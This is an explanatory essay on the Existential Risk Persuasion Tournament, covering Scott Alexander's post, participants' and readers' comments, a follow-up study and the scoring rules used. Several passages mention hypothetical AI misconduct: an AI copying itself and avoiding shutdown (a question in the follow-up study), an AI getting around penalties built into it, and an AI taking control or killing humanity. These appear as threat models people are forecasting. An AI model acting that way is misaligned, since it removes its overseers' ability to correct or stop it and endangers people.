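# Scott Alexander and his readers on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

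## The tournament, Alexander's post and the readers' response

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better predictions from people, ran it from June to October 2022 and released the results in July 2023. The institute brought together experts on particular dangers and people who are unusually good at predicting things, and had them argue to see whether they could agree on probabilities. They mostly couldn't, and the experts' typical estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 was about eight times the forecasters'.

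Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in forecasting and the risks of AI. On 20 July 2023 he published "The Extinction Tournament", an essay on the results. The results were awkward for him because he thinks well of forecasting tournaments but also thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and neither group's estimate was close to his.

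### How the tournament worked

A superforecaster is someone who has forecast accurately in the past, mostly on short-range questions. In the XPT, a domain expert is a participant whom the institute recruited for knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons. In a post co-written with the institute, Rose Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, though a third-party summary reverses the last two figures. Recruitment was fairly broad. One software engineer applied after seeing the tournament mentioned on Alexander's blog, and was surprised to get in.

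Every participant had to answer the big questions about catastrophe and extinction. One participant counted 59 questions in all, many of them about nearer-term or more ordinary things, like the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 or the rise in global temperature.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history would qualify, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed perhaps 20% of the world's people but took decades. One reader objected that the main wave of the Black Death lasted only about seven years. Extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000, and at least one superforecaster said this threshold ruled out high probabilities. The institute did not ask about extinction from climate change. Climate experts had said in pilot interviews that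 the chance was extremely low, and that the damage would come too slowly to meet the five-year test for a catastrophe.

The forecasters then went through four stages:

1. Each person worked alone, giving probabilities and reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after reading and arguing with their teammates.
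3. The organisers merged the teams, so that a superforecaster who thought AI risk was hype might now share a group with somebody who worked on it.
4. Each team read what another team had written and made its final forecasts.

The tournament offered prize money for accuracy and for persuasion. Accuracy is easy enough to reward on questions about 2024, but the answers to questions about 2100 will come too late to pay the forecasters, and if humanity goes extinct nobody will be left to pay. For these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The persuasion prizes went to people whose written reasons improved other people's forecasts. Participants therefore had a financial motive to share good arguments and to listen to them.

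### The results

The institute's announcement of its report, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the overall medians, and Hadshar gives the medians for AI. A median is the answer with half the group above it and half below.

| Outcome | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
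| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

The groups' forecasts differ by only about a factor of two on catastrophe but by a factor of six on extinction, so a good part of the dispute is about whether a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. On AI, the ratio grows as the date gets closer, from roughly 8 for 2100 to 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because the superforecasters' figure is one in a million, and it isn't clear that anybody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk by thinking about it. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how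 to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Alexander goes further in his opening paragraphs, reproduced in Jeremiah Prophet's podcast edition of *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), writing that no amount of talk changed minds on either side. That is slightly too strong for individuals. One participant remembers changing a few forecasts after debate within the team, and seeing others do so, but not much movement once the teams exchanged write-ups. Others recall that the discussion never really got going.

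### Alexander's post

Alexander usually allows himself to disagree with experts when, for example, their incentives are bad or they don't understand probability very well. The XPT seemed to remove both reasons, because it included people with a proven record of good prediction as well as experts, and paid them all to be accurate. He wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat."

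Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, which is 11 times the expert median and nearly 90 times the superforecaster median. As a ratio, his estimate was further from the experts' than theirs was from the superforecasters', so siding with the experts would still have left him with a large disagreement to explain.

Alexander checked whether the forecasters had been sensible on other questions. He took centuries of data on natural pandemics to imply a base rate of about 25% per century, or 20% between 2022 and 2100. (The threshold here seems to have been killing 1% of humanity, lower than for other catastrophes.) The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander thought both answers reasonable because medicine has improved. To predict how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, both groups mostly extrapolated from how often it had done so before.

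In *AI #21* (2023), an edition of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the pandemic reasoning was badly wrong. He argued that the world now has far more people, living in conditions that help a pathogen spread, and that modern medicine did not do especially well against Covid-19. Even if Alexander was right about pandemics, that would not help much with AI, because AI extinction has no historical frequency to look up. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, a forecaster who gets a sensible number from a well-known historical frequency has shown little more than that he is not statistically illiterate.

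Alexander also considered whether the participants had understood the arguments. He suggested that many had not met the case for AI extinction before, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", who for all he knew might build robot arms. A couple of months of discussion alongside many other questions might not be enough. He relied on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most and had found it hard to get his colleagues to engage with the substance. Alexander added that when he heard the sceptics' arguments, they were the same ones he already found weak when other people made them. A reader replied that he felt exactly the same about the arguments for doom, and that a ten-year-old could follow them.

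The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of their shorter-range answers were soon out of date. The median superforecaster had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. By July 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The experts' median of $65 million looks much better, but only guesses that were too low could be proved wrong before the deadline, since spending could still rise. The superforecasters also expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, in 2060. The experts said 2045. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already close, and that a pass by the 2030s was likely.

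Alexander used Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to make a rough guess at how much the forecasters would have changed their minds if asked again. Between summer 2022 and when he wrote his post, Metaculus users had raised their estimate of a global catastrophe from 30% to 38%, and of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had moved by the same proportions, their estimate would have risen from 9% to about 11% for any catastrophe, and from about 2% to 5% for an AI catastrophe. This guess deserves limited weight because it applies one group's change of mind to a different group. Even if one accepts it, the 5% is the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, while Alexander's 33% was for extinction.

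Alexander also saw a problem with the timing explanation. The main news since 2022 was that powerful AI might come sooner, but most participants had already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can) by 2100. When the institute asked the superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%. Sceptical timelines therefore explain a factor of less than three in their disagreement with Alexander. Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed.

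Mowshowitz took this as a reason to dismiss the superforecasters altogether. As he read the results, they gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 and then hardly changed their other predictions. He thinks a world that builds machines as clever as people and carries on much as before is incoherent, and that forecasters who expect one don't understand what AGI is. He complained that the tournament had no question about the size of the economy in 2100 that could test this, but one of Alexander's readers noticed a similar question, about the chance that economic growth exceeds 15% by 2100. The median superforecaster said 2.75% and the median expert 25%.

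That fits Mowshowitz's diagnosis pretty well, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters were confused. Some had reasons for their forecasts. One, who has a doctorate in machine learning, told Alexander that the gains from personal computers took decades to appear in productivity statistics, and that an AI can only run the parts of society that people have handed over to it. That may be wrong, but it is an argument about AGI from someone who had thought about it.

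In the last part of the post, Alexander discussed how to handle such a disagreement. He distinguished the inside view, an estimate reached by weighing the arguments about the case itself, from the outside view, an estimate based on external evidence such as what well-qualified people believe or how similar cases turned out. His inside-view estimate was 33%, and the XPT was about the strongest outside-view evidence he could expect to get.

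As one compromise, Alexander suggested acting on the outside view, as a good citizen, but still telling other people his inside-view number. This would avoid double counting. If he adopted the experts' figure and then announced it, a reader who averaged his estimate with theirs would count the experts twice and lose whatever Alexander knew independently. He ended up moving part of the way toward the experts' figure. One reader told him the update was about the right size, and another said it should have been much bigger.

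### The readers

The main record of the discussion is the comment thread under the post. About a dozen comments come from people who say they took part in the tournament. If these are all different people, they make up around 7% of the participants, and there is no reason to think they are typical. They include a biology expert, several superforecasters, the software engineer who joined through the blog and someone who dropped out early. Nobody checked what they said about themselves. Their comments are good evidence of what happened inside their own teams, but much weaker evidence about the tournament as a whole.

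Many participants complained about the process, especially the number of questions. Some superforecasters defended their low numbers by pointing out how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. Readers who had not taken part were more inclined to argue about deference: whether experts in a danger exaggerate it, whether a good record of predicting events a year away means anything for 2100, and whether Alexander needed anyone's permission to disagree. The results changed some people's views. One reader with a moderate knowledge of AI, who had thought the extreme scenarios far-fetched, said his estimate that AI leads to something very bad had changed by an order of magnitude. He was swayed by the experts' 87% chance of AGI by 2100.

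Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote outside the thread that he had updated "essentially not at all". He thought the tournament had failed to produce serious thinking about existential risk, and that this showed such thinking is hard to produce. A participant had told him, however, that the engagement was good but hadn't changed anyone's opinion.

In the 31 July 2023 edition of his forecasting column, *Mantic Monday 7/31/23: Room Temperature Superforecaster*, Alexander promised a "Highlights From The Comments" post once the institute had published the rest of its results. That post seems never to have appeared. The *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* page in a machine-built index of the blog lists only the original essay and that column as mentioning the tournament, and the blog's podcast has no such episode between July 2023 and March 2024.

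## Who took part and how well they argued

Several participants in the tournament said, roughly, in the comments under Alexander's post that the forecasters weren't very good or weren't really trying. If that were true, it would be the simplest reason to ignore the tournament's numbers, and Alexander wouldn't have to explain why he disagreed with some of the best forecasters in the world.

### What the participants saw

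One participant believed the institute had classed them as a superforecaster, and said they weren't one. They said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than what ordinary people write on the internet. By their account, one teammate thought humanity couldn't die out unless God ended the world. Another participant remembered answers that made no sense. Some people thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, and one forecast that fewer than 100 humans would live in the entire future.

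The participant who dropped out had no background in research or forecasting. They put a lot of thought into the first stage, but in the team stage nobody, themselves included, got a discussion going, and they asked the organisers to withdraw them. They had found it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 questions, and compared the exercise to a push poll, a survey whose real purpose is to plant an opinion. They also admitted to having been sceptical of forecasting tournaments from the start.

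The biology expert thought advances in synthetic biology made a biological catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters believed, but couldn't convince them, partly because the tournament's rule about hazardous information kept participants from describing ways to kill a lot of people. Without those details, the superforecasters had little reason to change their forecasts. On AI, the same expert went with what everyone else was predicting. This shouldn't have affected the experts' 3% median for AI extinction, because the institute calculated that figure from the AI experts only.

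Other participants thought the process worked reasonably well. One said that several teammates wrote detailed, well-supported rationales and that most of the others made an acceptable effort. The organisers also gave participants estimates from people who worry about AI, such as the philosopher Toby Ord. Merging with the experts changed little, partly because this participant's team had already considered many routes to extinction. Participants discussed AI a lot, but this didn't change their minds. But an expert who commented under McCluskey's post, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, though not by enough to matter much overall.

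These accounts can all be true, because each person saw only a small part of the tournament. Some teams evidently barely functioned while others did fine, but we can't tell from the comments how many there were of each, especially since people with complaints have more reason to comment.

Bad forecasters also shift a median less than one might expect. According to McCluskey, 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction. (This suggests that the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and that Hadshar swapped the two numbers.) If a fifth of the 88 should not have been included, and all of them gave answers near zero, removing them would move the median only to what is now the 60th percentile. It's hard to see how that would raise it from 0.38% to anywhere near Alexander's 33%.

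Silent team members are a bigger problem for the tournament's other main result, that months of debate failed to bring the groups' views closer together. If only a fifth or a third of a team was talking, it isn't very surprising that the team didn't converge.

### McCluskey's critique

McCluskey wrote the most detailed criticism of the tournament by a participant. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. As far as he could tell, the institute had picked experts who had published something respectable on AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks. He thought this made them more reliable than pundits or politicians, but maybe not by much, and he wasn't sure the organisers had the money or prestige to attract anyone better.

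He was no more impressed by what his fellow superforecasters knew about AI. Many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had some sympathy, since anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a favourite subject, that he had mostly forgotten smart people thought this way, and he had no answer ready. His own impression was that AI had overtaken about 10% of human thinking by 2022, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, but he couldn't support it with solid evidence. This weakens his complaint a little, because the superforecasters can't have ignored an argument he wasn't yet able to make.

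McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the discussion far too thinly. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of the 59, and encouraged them to look at more. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought a couple of weeks had produced most of the benefit, and that the time teams spent writing wikis and reading each other's added almost nothing. The website was so complicated that people often entered forecasts in the wrong order and accidentally hid them from teammates. He would rather have dropped most of the questions and argued about when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

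The institute described an exchange of millions of words. Two million words would be only about 12,000 per participant, or 200 per participant for each of the 59 questions.

The experts were also less persistent than the superforecasters. The AI extinction question drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 experts in other fields, so the AI experts' 3% estimate is the median of about 27 forecasts. An optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment drew answers from 33 superforecasters, 2 domain experts and 5 others. McCluskey expected this imbalance to put mild peer pressure on the experts. He also worried that reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink, although he thought the incentives might have been too weak to do much harm.

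Some opinions did change. The superforecasters became more sceptical about AI as the tournament went on, and the AI experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run from $10 billion to $180 million. By July 2023 McCluskey had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single forthcoming model, so the discussion may well have made their forecast worse. He suspected that most of the updating was "the blind leading the blind." His own most surprising update came when someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count as a risk not caused by humans. He raised his estimate of extinction from such risks from 0.01% to 2%, about five times the median superforecaster's estimate for AI.

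Not everyone in the tournament was as ignorant of machine learning as the participants McCluskey encountered. The superforecaster with a doctorate in the subject gave Alexander several reasons for a low estimate besides the slow spread of new technology and the difficulty of killing everyone. This forecaster said that Alexander was assuming a single AI with perfect malevolence, when there would probably be many AIs with competing interests, and that developers could limit the danger by building penalties into the algorithm. People who worry about AI would reply that nobody knows how to write a penalty that a much cleverer system can't get around. The forecaster anticipated this and answered that getting around it would take malevolence as well as intelligence. People who know the subject disagree about this, and it's not obvious that more reading would settle it.

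Another participant agreed with McCluskey's critique but applied it to the people worried about AI. In this participant's experience, they mostly had a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with the serious technical objections to their view. Both could be right if the teams had few people on either side who understood machine learning.

There is one superforecaster whose views we can follow from both ends. McCluskey counted as his main success a man who had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, who worked out mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. He later turned up in Alexander's comments, still a sceptic. (A reader defended his original doubt, on the grounds that Pearl's methods work once somebody has assumed a causal structure,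 but that learning the structure from raw data is still unsolved.)

This man explained that his estimate was low because about twelve things would all have to happen, from the invention of AGI, through advances in robotics and governments giving up power to a single system, to a failure to monitor it. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance gets 0.9¹², or 28%, while someone who gives each step 70% gets 1.4%. Two people who disagree modestly about every step can therefore differ by a factor of 20 in their final estimates.

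The weak point is the assumption that all twelve steps are necessary. If four of them are not, the 1.4% becomes 5.8%. The man accepted that some steps were nearly certain and that there could be risk without a particular one. But he had clearly thought about how AI might kill everyone, which Alexander suspected many participants had never done.

### Whether the experts were already worried

Readers who sided with the superforecasters objected that people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it, and that people whose careers depend on a danger have reasons to keep believing in it. One reader argued that the experts' real field was extinction from AI, not AI itself, so they naturally gave higher numbers.

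*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, repeats the institute's description of the tournament's experts, who included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories but also generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI risk is one of the most important problems in the world. The organisers had advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

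However, a person might go to such a meetup because they had studied AI and become worried. If self-selection explained the whole gap, we would also expect a similar gap in every field, since people who study nuclear war chose their subject too. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, but that the difference was much larger for AI. Perhaps selection was stronger in AI. During the tournament, one participant asked AI experts at a conference about extinction, and one replied that if there was a problem we would simply turn it off. A few conversations are weak evidence, but if the tournament's AI experts were more worried than their colleagues, Alexander's position would be weaker, because his 33% would be even further from what the field believes.

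The background material may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, and one reader suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from that number. A participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought the material had instead pushed forecasts down, because people took Ord's estimate of 10% as the doomer position and didn't want to look crazier than that.

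The institute later scored 38 of the near-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall, which makes it hard to argue that only one of them was badly chosen.

### The institute's follow-up

Another study by the institute's staff addressed the complaint that the two sides never properly took in each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues name Alexander and quote McCluskey among the readers who had suspected this. They ran the study in April and May 2023, before Alexander wrote his post, because the lack of convergence had puzzled them too.

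Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part in the study. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for it. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

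The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers would change their minds.

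They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited anything that sounds like an argument, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who had corrected a typo.

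Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that low engagement or weak participants explain the disagreement, particularly as each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That seems right, and it is now hard to maintain that any intelligent person who spends enough time on the case for AI risk will accept it. But people who had stayed below 1% throughout the XPT, and had written good defences of that number, were probably among the hardest to persuade. The superforecasters McCluskey complained about, who wrote AI off as hype without looking very hard, were less likely to be in the study. Some of them might have changed their minds after 80 hours, and we can't tell from the study how far the median of all 88 would have shifted.

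More surprisingly, the groups agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. On the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic still gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

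Short-term predictions explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would discover an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it were no. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each answer by how likely the participants thought it was, and calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

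The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how quickly AI will develop.

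This reflected more general differences in how the two groups think. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign that those people had learned something new.

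## What the extinction question measured

A reader could misunderstand the participants' numbers even if the participants were competent and argued well. Some readers thought a population below 5,000 was such an extreme outcome that a low probability for it was weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Others doubted that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of something so rare.

### Fewer than 5,000 survivors

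One superforecaster in Alexander's comments thought the threshold mattered most. The forecaster argued that the population could fall that far only if the whole world became uninhabitable, or if an AI hunted down desert nomads, Amazon tribes, the inhabitants of every Pacific island and the billionaires in their New Zealand bunkers. Whole countries had cut themselves off from Covid-19. The forecaster put the risk from AI at about 3%, including methods nobody has thought of yet, and said a higher estimate wasn't justified for this question.

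The superforecaster with a machine learning doctorate argued that if all the world's governments conspired to exterminate humanity, they wouldn't have enough nuclear weapons and would struggle to find a disease as deadly as Ebola and as infectious as a cold. The uncontacted tribes alone contain more than 5,000 people. An AI that controlled everything would face the same limits. It would also need power stations, so it couldn't kill the people who maintain them until machines could do their jobs. Another reader, who had worked on supply chains, said that supply chains are very easy to sabotage and survive wars and disasters only because people constantly find ways around problems. New technology also spreads slowly, which would make all this harder.

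These arguments are stronger against an AI that attacks soon after its invention than against one that waits, because people may automate the power stations in the meantime. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' write-ups, sceptics argued that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing people in remote places. Others described ways it could kill them without having to find them, such as using up resources that humans need or cooling the planet. Someone who expects extinction as a side effect of this kind can answer 30% without misreading the question, even though the threshold makes extinction harder to reach.

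The tournament's own numbers give a rough idea of how much the threshold matters.

| AI risk by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Expert figure divided by superforecaster figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

If the threshold were the main source of disagreement, the groups would roughly agree about catastrophe and part company over extinction. In fact they are already more than a factor of five apart on catastrophe, and the threshold adds only another factor of 1.4. (Dividing one median by another is crude, since the person in the middle may differ from question to question.)

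This is unlike the result for all causes together, where the gap grows from about twofold to about sixfold. A likely reason is that nuclear war accounts for much of the superforecasters' total for catastrophe, and they thought a nuclear catastrophe would almost never kill everyone. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, a ratio of 54 to 1. For AI the ratio is less than 6 to 1, so they thought an AI catastrophe was unusually likely to kill everyone.

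The threshold also explains little of the superforecasters' disagreement with Alexander. Their 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity is about a fifteenth of his 33% for extinction. The superforecaster who defended the low numbers gave 3%, eight times the group's median, so most of the others must have had further reasons for going lower.

### Survival without control

Humanity could also permanently lose control of its future to AI without dying out. A reader of Hadshar's post asked how likely the forecasters would have thought this was, and guessed that their answer would fall between the extinction and catastrophe figures. It might be higher than either, because an AI that took over while killing hardly anyone would count towards neither question. Somebody familiar with the institute's work replied that the organisers had probably chosen extinction and catastrophe because they are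 easier to define.

This makes some popular comparisons misleading. Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which could happen with billions of people still alive. His estimate is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but they answered a narrower question with an earlier deadline.

The sceptics in the follow-up study ended with a 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe, even though the study defined that more broadly than extinction. But the definition doesn't obviously cover a future in which people live comfortably and no longer make any important decisions. Someone who mainly fears disempowerment can therefore accept every XPT number and remain about as worried as before.

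### The deadline

A reader with a degree in ecology and evolutionary biology pointed out that extinction is usually slow. A disaster this century might doom the species but leave 100,000 people alive, and the last humans could die a thousand years later. The XPT would not count this as extinction by 2100.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The superforecasters' median was 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. The gap therefore shrank from a factor of six to a little over two, a bigger change than replacing extinction with catastrophe made in the main tournament. The comparison is imperfect because only 23 experts answered and the survey question didn't specify the 5,000 threshold or AI as the cause. But the result fits the follow-up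 study, where many of the sceptics' doubts were about how soon things would happen.

The survey also changes how much assuming AGI appears to raise forecasters' estimates of the risk. The superforecasters who took the survey had a median of 0.225% in the tournament, lower than the full group's 0.38%. Assuming AGI raised their own median more than fourfold, but the increase looks less than threefold if their survey answer is compared with the full group's tournament median.

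### Other dangers and countermeasures

One reader suggested that superforecasters gave lower estimates because they considered all the dangers together. Humanity can't be wiped out by both AI and an engineered virus, so a person who takes the virus seriously should lower their estimate for AI. An AI expert might forget to do this.

The possibility that something else kills everyone first does lower the AI figure, but only slightly. If other causes had a 5% chance of killing everyone before AI could, the AI figure would fall by about a twentieth, from 3% to 2.85%. To lower it from 3% to 0.38%, other causes would need an 87% chance of killing everyone first, and the superforecasters put extinction from all causes at only 1%. The institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, also reports that participants who gave higher numbers for AI tended to give higher numbers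 for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If competition between causes had much influence on the forecasts, we would expect the opposite.

Another reader wondered whether the experts were estimating what would happen if nobody fixed the problem, while the superforecasters allowed for people fixing it. Nothing in the question's wording suggests that forecasters should assume nobody would. Some of the concerned participants in the follow-up study also lowered their estimates when governments began to take AI seriously, which they wouldn't have done if they had been ignoring society's response.

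Another complaint was that the tournament covered only the harm AI might do, when AI might also prevent a pandemic or a war. This is true of the AI question, which doesn't subtract any lives AI might save. Someone deciding whether the world should build AGI would need estimates of both the harm and the benefit. But this omission doesn't explain why two groups answering the same question disagreed.

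### Brier scores and rare events

Tournaments usually identify superforecasters by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. A lower score is better. One of Alexander's readers argued that this is a bad way to find people who are good at estimating very small probabilities, because the score penalizes an error of ten percentage points equally near 0% and near 50%.

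This is correct. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Being wrong adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty that even a perfect forecaster gets, where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. Suppose the true chance of AI extinction is 3% and someone says 0.38%. The extra penalty is (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Someone who says 47.38% when the truth is 50% gets the same extra penalty, although the first forecast is wrong by a factor of about eight and the second is nearly right. A ten-point error on an ordinary question adds 0.01, as much as about fifteen of these eightfold errors.

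The usual alternative is a logarithmic score, in which a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It penalises the 0.38% forecast about 26 times as heavily as the 47.38% one, and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. Some of the superforecasters would risk that penalty, because they entered exactly zero for AI extinction. The same reader had managed a superforecaster who often gave 0% to realistic possibilities because they were "just not going to happen."

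The reader also said that someone who rounds 10% risks down to zero has a 50% chance of getting through ten such questions unpunished. The right figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the questions are independent, so many people who round down would still go unpunished. Even when one of the ten events happens, their average Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.10 against 0.09 for someone who correctly said 10% every time.

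However, even with a better scoring rule, rare events happen too seldom to test forecasters on a small number of questions. If 23 independent questions each have a true chance of 3%, there is about an even chance that none of the events happens. In that case, someone who said 0.38% beats someone who said 3% under either rule. The logarithmic score would make rare events count for more alongside ordinary questions, but forecasters would still need to answer hundreds of rare-event questions before we could learn much from their records. So a superforecaster's record doesn't show whether 0.38% is right or too low. The experts' 3% isn't supported by a better record, since nobody chose them for their scores.

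### Predicting other forecasters

For 2100 the tournament relied on reciprocal scoring instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into independent groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. Alexander had explained in an earlier column, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, that if everybody expects the others to try for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

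Forecasters could also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once each expects the others to give one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to match her.

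This assumes that everyone who works hard expects others who work hard to reach the same answer. In the XPT, people who had worked hard disagreed by large factors, and they clearly knew this after months of discussion.

A forecaster might also shade an honest opinion towards what the others are likely to say. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best forecast is then

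(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to be unbiased, the two estimates are the same and she reports that number. But if she believes the probability is 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the two equal weight, she will report 10.5%.

The XPT reduced this problem. Hadshar says participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. That partly answers McCluskey's worry about groupthink. But it also means that participants were scored on a question about 2100 by how well they predicted their colleagues' answers, whatever they believed about AI themselves.

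Private information is another weak point, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other side won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. The biology expert in the XPT had information that the hazard rule prevented participants from sharing, so this remedy couldn't work there.

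The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public ten questions about things like Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month, and analysed answers from 1,284 of them. They randomly assigned people to three groups, promising the first prizes for good Brier scores, the second (the reciprocal group) prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third (the controls) prizes drawn by lot. On the main measure, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. Scores are in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower is better. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than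 the Brier group but still better than the controls.

So paying people to predict what good forecasters will say can make them nearly as careful as paying them to predict events. But the events in this case were less than four weeks away, and the panel people were trying to match was good at such questions. People disagree about whether the XPT's superforecasters are good at the kind of question they were given.

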